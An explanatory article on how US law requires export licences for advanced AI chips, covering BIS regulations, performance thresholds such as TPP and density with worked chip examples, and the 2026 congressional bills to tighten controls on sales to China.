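# Export licences for advanced AI chips under US law, and the dispute over tighter controls

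## What an export licence is and how AI chips came to need one

An export licence is a government's permission for one particular export, with a named buyer, a stated quantity and a set of conditions. Most goods leave the United States without one. Chips for training and running large AI models need one when bound for China and certain other destinations, because the US government treats them as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The same processor can draft emails or help design weapons, and an exporter cannot tell from the hardware which use a buyer intends.

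Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of these chips, and AMD is its smaller American rival. The licence requirement for their best products dates from October 2022 and rests on rules that the Commerce Department wrote and can change. Congress is now close to writing stricter terms into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill contains three measures on chips and that the House could vote on it that week. None of the three was law on that date.

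### Who has the power to require a licence

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress authorised the President to control exports of military equipment. The controls expanded to civilian goods during the war, and the Export Control Act of 1949 set up the first comprehensive peacetime controls. These powers usually had an expiry date. The last of the old statutes lapsed in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the licensing system in force by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) replaced this arrangement with powers that have no expiry date.

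ECRA requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction (U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*), but it sets no limit on any particular chip. Under the next section of the Code, the Secretary of Commerce acts on the President's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does the daily work. It runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Each entry on that list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, provided they pass certain performance thresholds.

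Only Congress can amend the statute, ECRA, but BIS can revise the regulations under it, the EAR, and the list they contain by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The performance limits on AI chips and the rules for licensing them have so far come from BIS, which is why an administration can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress, and why the terms have sometimes reversed within months.

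Supporters and opponents of tighter controls can both cite the same paragraph of the statute's statement of policy in the U.S. Code. It says that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and then adds: "Such leadership requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets." The executive branch must keep evaluating how the controls affect that competitiveness.

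Congress has had limited ways to check how BIS uses this discretion. BIS used to publish an annual report on trade with China, but it has issued none since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A law of 19 August 2025 now requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications and enforcement. *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025) notes that the requirement covers dealings with companies on certain BIS watch lists in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. These reports come after the fact and give Congress no say over a licence.

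### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

US export controls continue to apply to an item after it leaves the country. Suppose a company in Texas sells a server full of controlled AI chips to a data-centre operator in Singapore and ships it there. This is an export. If the operator ships the server on to a firm in Malaysia a year later, that is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* defines as sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.

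The Malaysian firm then sells the server to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur. US law still applies, even though the server does not cross a border, because the sale is an in-country transfer. The U.S. Code (2019) defines this as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) uses almost the same wording. The firm could therefore make an in-country transfer without selling anything, for instance by switching the server from weather forecasting to work for a foreign army. Whether any of these steps needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the people involved and the use.

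Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an item that merely passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules for China by shipping a server to Shenzhen through Singapore. The same regulation treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which matters more for chip designs than for finished chips.

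All three definitions are written for cases where the machine moves, or where its user or use changes. Renting time on it over the internet fits them poorly. As a result, existing restrictions stop China from buying advanced chips but not from using them through a cloud provider, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (June 2026). Several current proposals are meant to close that gap.

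### How US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai never enters the United States, so under the definitions above it might seem to fall outside US law.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan is covered if its designers used American software or its factory used American-derived tools, the finished chip matches an entry that the rule covers, and it is going to a destination or party that the rule covers. Shipping that chip from Taiwan to China then counts as a reexport, and the seller needs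 a licence from BIS just as the company in Texas would. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world depends on some American tools or software, so the first condition rarely excludes a chip.

BIS expanded the rule in stages. In 2020, it extended the rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2022, BIS extended it to certain advanced computing items made abroad, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, and in December 2024 BIS applied it to more chips and to the machines that make them.

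The rule's weak point is that foreign governments sometimes object when their companies have to obey American law in their own countries. The Dutch government has objected to one of the pending bills on behalf of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines (the tools that print circuits onto silicon), according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### From a presumption of approval to outright denial

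A sale that needs a licence may still go ahead, depending on the licence review policy, which is the standard that officials apply to an application.

The mildest review policy is a presumption of approval, under which BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts, with no stated presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show why it should be granted. Under what the regulations call a policy of denial, officials refuse every application the policy covers.

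A presumption of denial is easily mistaken for a ban. BIS itself clarified in October 2023 that it leaves room to consider and approve individual cases. Nor does a place on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that it considers a security or foreign-policy risk, mean that trade stops. Between November 2020 and April 2021, according to reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, BIS licensed exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both of them on the list. (That is the value BIS permitted, and actual shipments may have been smaller.)

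BIS can also let sellers export without applying for a licence. A licence exception waives the requirement in defined cases, and a general licence authorises a whole class of transactions at once. The October 2022 rule came with a temporary general licence for companies that made items in China for use elsewhere. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would forbid general licences for AI chips bound for China and would make denying licences for the strongest chips a legal duty rather than a policy.

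### How the rules changed between 2022 and 2026

Before 2022 the government controlled chip exports mostly by restricting sales to particular companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which left the rest of the Chinese market open and gave listed firms a reason to restructure. Huawei sold its phone business, Honor, to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and Honor could buy American technology again because BIS did not list it. In 2022 BIS added controls on exports of the chips themselves to all of China. The Congressional Research Service is the main source for events in this timeline up to August 2025.

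- 7 October 2022: BIS announced that advanced AI chips and the computers containing them would need a licence for China, a rule whose aims, according to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, included cutting off China's access to chips for AI and supercomputing.
- October 2023: BIS extended the requirement to chips that Nvidia had modified for China so that they fell just below the 2022 limits.
- 15 January 2025: In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers.
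- April 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
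- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.
- Also in 2025: Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill, and succeeded, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, recalls.
- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0.
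- 30 April 2026: Jim Banks, a Republican, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate.
- July 2026: Banks secured a place for his bill in the Senate's version of the NDAA, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objection to the plan to put three export-control measures in the bill.
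- 22 July 2026: The House passed its own version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, as Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported.
- 3 December 2026: Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose consent the three measures needed to give it.
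- 8 December 2026: The negotiated text appeared as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

The handling of the H20 explains much of the pressure for a statute. The same administration required a licence for the chip and then, within about four months, approved its sale in return for a share of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service notes that this arrangement may conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with ECRA, which forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence. Some former officials objected more broadly that the government was trading national security decisions for commercial concessions. They were also worried that in July 2025 BIS lifted a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

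The White House rejects the charge of weakness. Its spokesman told Roll Call in September 2026 that the administration had imposed the most rigorous export controls in modern history, and that Democrats were in an awkward position to complain because the Biden administration had also let Nvidia sell certain chips to China. That reply is about who has been stricter and does not answer Warren's argument that legislation, rather than talks with Beijing, should set the terms.

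The security side wants Congress to write limits on chips and chipmaking equipment into law, so that no administration can give them up in negotiations, and to require exporters to track where their chips go. The industry side wants Congress to drop these bills and let American firms compete freely abroad, because it expects visible government control over their products to drive customers to foreign rivals.

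The defence bill is the most likely way for any of these measures to become law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiations have already changed the bill's contents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had argued for strict controls before a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire, 2025). He told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version of the MATCH Act in the final text is softer than the original. He also said the legislation would bar exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months.

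| Bill | What it would control | Latest status, as of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and other countries of concern, with notice to Congress and a ban on the strongest chips | In the negotiated defence bill, with an 18-month ban on Blackwell chips; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | The whereabouts of chips after export, through location tracking or inventory monitoring | In the negotiated defence bill; not yet law |
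| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, including equipment from allied countries | In the negotiated defence bill in softened form; not yet law |
| GAIN AI Act | The order in which chipmakers serve customers, with American buyers ahead of buyers in countries of concern | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill; not among the three chip measures in the 2026 text |
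| Remote Access Security Act | Use of controlled chips from a distance, for example by renting them through a cloud provider | The House passed it in January 2026 as H.R. 2683; the negotiated defence bill has its own licence requirement for remote access |

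## Deciding whether a chip is controlled

Under the present rules, whether a chip needs an export licence depends largely on its peak computing speed and on that speed divided by the area of its silicon. An exporter starts with the chip's datasheet and compares these two numbers with the limits in ECCN 3A090. The AI OVERWATCH Act would keep both measures, add limits on how fast a chip moves data, and set a higher threshold above which BIS would have to refuse every licence for China.

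### Total processing performance

Neural networks consist mostly of one operation repeated an enormous number of times: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Engineers call this multiply-accumulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out ECCN 3A090 in full, bases its measure of speed on that operation:

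TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet, in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

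Chips work faster on shorter numbers, often twice as fast when the bit length halves, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to cancel this out. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts. Exporters must also use the highest speed claimed in the manufacturer's literature, even if the chip runs slower in practice.

The usual mistake in calculating TPP is to use a chip's speed with sparsity. Sparsity lets recent Nvidia chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles their speed on suitable data, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled figure. BIS counts only dense calculations, which skip no zeros. Nvidia lists 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits for the H200. Manuals+'s *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* reproduces the datasheet for the closely related H100, which has the same figure and a footnote that gives speeds without sparsity as half as high. So the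 H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. An exporter who forgot to halve the listed speed would get 31,664 and conclude that the Senate bill bans the chip.

Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs form, provides a cross-check. It covers the import tariff on certain chips that took effect in January 2026, and that tariff uses the same formula. One of the tariff's two bands covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H200 falls inside this band, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

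### Performance density and the present limits

A limit on TPP alone would leave an easy way out. A manufacturer could cut a large chip into two smaller ones, each under the limit, and sell the customer twice as many. Performance density closes that route:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and one package may hold several. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that manufacturers have used in nearly all advanced chips for the past decade. Cutting a die in half also halves its TPP, so the density stays the same. The H200's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

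ECCN 3A090 has two sets of limits for processors:

- **3A090.a:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The weaker the chip, the higher its performance density must be before the entry applies to it. For data-centre chips in the 3A090.b range, an exporter may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which replaces the application with advance notice to BIS. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, controls high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor) sold on its own.

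BIS last changed its chip rules on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to these limits.

### How Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit

Each set of limits so far has led to a chip designed to fall just under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first set, which controlled a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed much like TPP and 600 GB/s in exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but had a 400 GB/s link. The H800 likewise kept the H100's TPP of 15,832 but cut the link from 900 GB/s to 400.

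Slower links are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned that chips outside its limits could still train AI models nearly as well as the ones it controlled. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original test with the present one. The new test no longer considered link speed, and both chips were controlled on the basis of their arithmetic performance alone.

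Nvidia then made the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but keeps its other main capabilities. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. (The density is low partly because circuits that Nvidia has disabled still count towards the chip's area.) Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or piece of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A chip with 15% of the H100's TPP could therefore still be very useful for running language models.

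The licence requirement of April 2025 addressed this with a limit on bandwidth. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or the two combined. Because the control came in a letter to Nvidia, the H20 still passes every test in the published text of 3A090. Nvidia's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

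### Covered and restricted chips in the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4456, would put the bandwidth limits into statute beside the older ones. A data-centre chip would be a covered integrated circuit, and need a licence for any country of concern, if it had any of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more
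- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a sum of 1,700 GB/s or more.

The first three lines match the combined outer boundary of 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so chips in the 3A090.b range would need a licence, where today a notice may be enough. The limit on the sum of the two bandwidths stops a designer from bringing each one close to its own limit. The bill also covers anything BIS classifies under 3A090 or 4A090, and products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar".

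The bill takes its definitions of TPP and density from the control list as it stood on 1 January 2026, but its list of definitions covers neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth. The nearest official definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its memory bandwidth covers all the working memory a chip can reach, whether in the same package or outside it. Its interconnect bandwidth is the two-way total over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. If Congress means something else, some chips near the limits could be controlled under one definition but not the other.

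A covered chip would also be a restricted integrated circuit if it had a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 21 or more. BIS would have to refuse every licence for such chips. Chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would face much lower limits. The January 2026 rule, under which BIS considers the H200 and similar chips case by case, also sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000. It limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 GB/s as well, but has no density limit.

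The restricted class was added later. H.R. 6875, the House version of December 2025, had the same limits for covered chips but no class of banned ones. By June 2026 its sponsor, Brian Mast of Florida, had adopted the Senate's limits. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), his proposed addition to the defence bill, contains them unchanged. The Senate bill's ban has no end date, whereas the negotiated text of 8 December 2026 bars Blackwell chips for 18 months.

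### Six chips worked through

The table applies both sets of limits to six chips, using the manufacturers' figures for 8-bit speed without sparsity. Nvidia has published the die areas of the H200's processor and the RTX 5090. The die areas for the B200 and the MI325X are outside estimates, so the densities calculated from them are approximate. The half-size Blackwell is a hypothetical chip with one of the B200's two dies and half its memory. Nvidia has considered a single-die Blackwell chip for China, but it would be based on a later model than the B200.

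| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Existing rule | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 4,000 | Below every limit in 3A090; needs a licence because of the April 2025 letter | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 20,919 ÷ 2,400 = about 9 | 6,000 | 3A090.a | Covered |
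| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 36,000 ÷ 1,600 = about 22.5 | 8,000 | 3A090.a | Restricted |
| Half-size Blackwell | 2,250 × 8 = 18,000 | 18,000 ÷ 800 = about 22.5 | 4,000 | 3A090.a | Restricted, because of its density |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 838 × 8 = 6,704 | 6,704 ÷ 750 = 8.9 | 1,792 | 3A090.a, but a licence exception may apply | Neither covered nor restricted |

The H200 is below both of the bill's limits, but it is close only to the density limit. Its TPP is a quarter below the limit of 21,000, while its density is about 7% below the limit of 21. If Nvidia had fitted the same circuits onto 750 mm² of silicon, the bill would ban the chip.

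AMD's MI325X has an even thinner margin. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives it a TPP of 20,800, based on a rounded speed of 1,300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. AMD's own figure is slightly higher and puts the chip 81 points, or 0.4%, below the limit. (The tariff form's second band, which fits the MI325X, begins above 20,800, so the rounded figure would just miss it.) BIS uses the highest speed a manufacturer claims, so a slightly higher claim from AMD could get the chip banned. Density poses no such problem for the MI325X, because its computing dies sit on top of larger dies that handle memory and connections, and both kinds count towards the area. If only the computing dies counted, its density would be about 23.

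For the B200, the result depends on whether the listed speed is dense or sparse. The-dsvolk's *NVIDIA DC Chips Comparison* lists 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits as a sparse speed, which would give a TPP of 18,000 and mean the chip passes the speed test. That label appears to be wrong. The same table also labels the H100's dense 16-bit speed as sparse, and Nvidia advertises 72,000 TFLOPS with sparsity for a machine with eight B200s, which is 9,000 per chip with sparsity and 4,500 without it.

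A density limit can catch chips that pass limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, such as the half-size Blackwell. That chip is under both ceilings in the January 2026 rule and fails to qualify only because it was not already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Under the Senate bill, its die would have to be larger than 857 mm² to bring its density below 21. A standard lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² in one exposure, which leaves almost no room to get under the limit by enlarging the die.

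### Newer chips and gaming cards

The bill's cutoff date leads to an odd result. A chip that first goes on sale after 1 January 2026 would be restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. BIS would have to refuse a licence for a new chip with half the H200's TPP, but the H200 could still be licensed.

For most new designs, the effective limit is lower than 4,800. The bill also restricts a new chip with a TPP of 1,600 if its density reaches 3.2, and a modern die with that TPP would have to be larger than 500 mm² to stay below that density. A new chip with a tenth of the H200's computing speed would therefore usually be banned.

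The sequence from the A800 to the H20 suggests a reason for letting only old models qualify, which is that companies then have little reason to design another chip for China just under the limits. But the bill's bandwidth limits apply only to the covered class, not the restricted one, so a new chip with the H20's modest processing speed and low performance density could have memory of any speed and stay outside the restricted class. It would need a licence, which BIS would remain free to grant.

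The date will also cause arguments over what counts as a new chip. The bill refers to an integrated circuit "first marketed for sale" after 1 January 2026 but does not define the phrase. An H200 with more memory, or with part of its circuitry disabled, might count as an old product or a new one, and a sale worth billions of dollars could depend on the answer.

The other oddity is that the bill leaves chips not "designed or marketed for use in a data center" out of both classes, however fast they are. BIS exempts such chips only when their TPP is below 4,800, so the RTX 5090 falls under 3A090.a, although the exporter may be able to ship it after giving notice. The bill would leave that rule in place but set no statutory limit for gaming cards, so BIS could relax the rule without asking Congress.

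There is a sensible case for the exclusion, since millions of people buy these cards to play games and requiring a licence for each shipment would be absurd. But the test depends on what the manufacturer intended, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a server regardless. Relabelling a data-centre chip as a workstation card is a less effective way around the rule, because the chip would still have been designed for a data centre and the exclusion would not apply.

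### What the factory can check

An exporter can do this arithmetic only if it knows the chip's true speed. Nvidia knows it, but a contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a customer's contract can stop the manufacturer from analysing the design files, and performance is hard to judge from them anyway. A dishonest customer can understate the speed, or have several modest dies packaged elsewhere into one powerful chip.

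From October 2023, BIS required manufacturers to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and inquire further about the chip. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, so a factory must now presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can set this presumption aside if a designer that BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips fewer ways to have it set aside.

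### Whether fixed limits can keep up

One objection to writing numbers into a statute is that chips change faster than statutes do. Nvidia's best data-centre chip had a TPP of about 5,000 in 2020, and its B200, announced in 2024, has 36,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the general point in a press release when the agency opened the way for H200 sales: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

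The Senate bill lets BIS change the limits for both classes, starting 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a document called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Each change must do no harm to national security, and a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which represents the agencies involved in licensing, must approve it. At least 30 days before a change takes effect, the department must also consult the responsible committees in Congress and send them an updated strategy. The House bill of 2025 set a wait of 18 months and required only the Operating Committee's majority vote.

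Twenty-four months is longer than any gap between the performance limits BIS has set for AI chips. It set them in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026, and the longest gap was 18 months. If the bill's procedure had applied from the start, the A800 and H800 might have stayed on sale in China for at least another year.

The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, because the waiting period mostly restrains BIS from loosening the limits. The covered class includes whatever BIS classifies under 3A090, so if a new design fell outside the bill's numerical limits, BIS could rewrite that entry the next day to cover it, and the statutory licence requirement would then apply. BIS could not add the design to the restricted class, but it could refuse the licences one by one. If BIS relaxed 3A090, the numbers in the statute would not change.

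Fixed limits also favour those who want strict controls. With a ceiling of 21,000 and a cut-off date of 1 January 2026, the strongest chips American firms may sell to China fall further behind the best ones every year, without anyone having to act. Chipmakers have more reason to worry about fixed limits, because by 2029 the H200 will be five years old and the bill would still ban new chips with a fraction of its power. They would then need the limits raised under the update power, and its conditions give any reluctant administration plenty of grounds to refuse.

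The bill also sets no deadline for the strategy that starts the clock. An administration that wanted chip sales would have a reason to hurry, because BIS must refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the strategy reaches Congress. An administration content with no sales could leave the strategy unwritten, and the limits would then stay fixed until Congress amended them.

Congress could have avoided some of this by writing future increases into the bill. BIS did so in its rule for factories, which raises the threshold for chips without high-bandwidth memory from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Such a schedule can also turn out to be wrong, but it lets a manufacturer starting a design today know which limit the finished chip will face.

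## Deciding whether the buyer and destination require a licence

Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on more than the buyer's address. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a U.S. Senate bill, BIS would have to require a licence if the buyer is located in a country of concern, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in one.

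Suppose a company runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia is not a country of concern, so the location test does not require a licence to export chips there. A licence would still be required under the headquarters test if the company's head office were in Shenzhen, or under the parent test if the company were based in Kuala Lumpur but were a subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm. That firm could buy chips for a data centre in Texas without an export licence, because the chips would not leave the United States.

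### What the bill adds to the present tests

On this point the bill mostly puts current rules into statute, because all three tests are already in section 742.6 of the EAR. A seller needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to Macau or to any country in BIS's Country Group D:5, which contains more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since October 2023, a seller has also needed a licence to sell the chips anywhere abroad to a company that has its headquarters in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent does.

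The bill's list of countries is shorter than the current one. It names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Belarus and Myanmar are in Country Group D:5 but not on the bill's list. Chips going there would still need a licence under the EAR, but BIS could change that requirement without asking Congress.

The House and Senate bills also list different countries. H.R. 6875, the House bill of December 2025, named a sixth country, Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". American forces captured Maduro about two weeks later, and the Senate bill leaves Venezuela out. The Senate bill lets the Secretary of State add any country that was in D:5 on 1 January 2026, so Venezuela could be put back on the list. The Secretary could not add Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, even if many chips went missing there, because neither was in that group.

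Every sale to a country of concern would now need its own application, with no general licences and few sales allowed on notice alone.

The bill does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". A firm could hold its board meetings in Singapore while its engineers and customers are in Beijing, and the bill gives an exporter no method for deciding where that firm is headquartered.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

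On paper, the regulations for a while required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the requirement worldwide but relaxed it according to a country's tier.

The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, whose companies could buy with few restrictions. The third tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, where BIS would normally refuse licences. Most of the world, from Poland and Switzerland to Singapore and the Gulf states, was in the second tier. There BIS would generally approve licences until a country's purchases for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or just under 50,000 H100s, and refuse them after that. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards that limit.

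Large cloud companies could build data centres that did not count towards the national caps if BIS approved the companies in advance. An American company with this approval had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining through third countries the chips it could not buy directly, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and close allies. But the tiers offended governments that considered themselves close allies. Ten European Union members were in the first tier and seventeen in the second, although goods move freely among all of them. Morrison Foerster attributes the rule's withdrawal in May 2025 to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS itself criticised the rule for burdening companies and damaging relations with the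 countries it placed in the second tier.

BIS never enforced the rule but left it in the regulations until 19 November 2026. For eighteen months, exporters had to rely on an announcement that BIS would not enforce it. Some parts of the rule restated older guidance, and exporters could not be sure that this guidance still applied.

### What now governs sales to the Gulf and South-East Asia

The November 2026 rule restored the earlier system, which bases the licence requirement on country groups. Exporters again need a licence for destinations in D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile proliferation concerns), as well as D:5. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all in D:4, so any advanced AI chip going to these Gulf countries needs a licence, even if an American company will own it.

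The US government has granted such licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Under the Diffusion Rule, these sales would have counted towards national caps unless BIS had approved the buyers in advance. There is now no cap, and the number of chips allowed depends on what each government or company can negotiate.

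The rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. A government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or be moved to a more restricted country group, which gives it a reason to police local resellers.

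Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The interim rule took effect with comments open until 19 January 2027, so the list of five countries could still change.

### Licence exceptions and the trusted American company

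The licence exceptions now in force depend on what the chip is or what the recipient will do with it. Notified Advanced Computing is mainly for gaming cards and weaker data-centre chips. Advanced Compute Manufacturing, the one exception from the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, lets companies send chips abroad for design, production or storage. It can cover shipments to a packaging plant in Malaysia, but not to a data centre that wants to run the finished chips.

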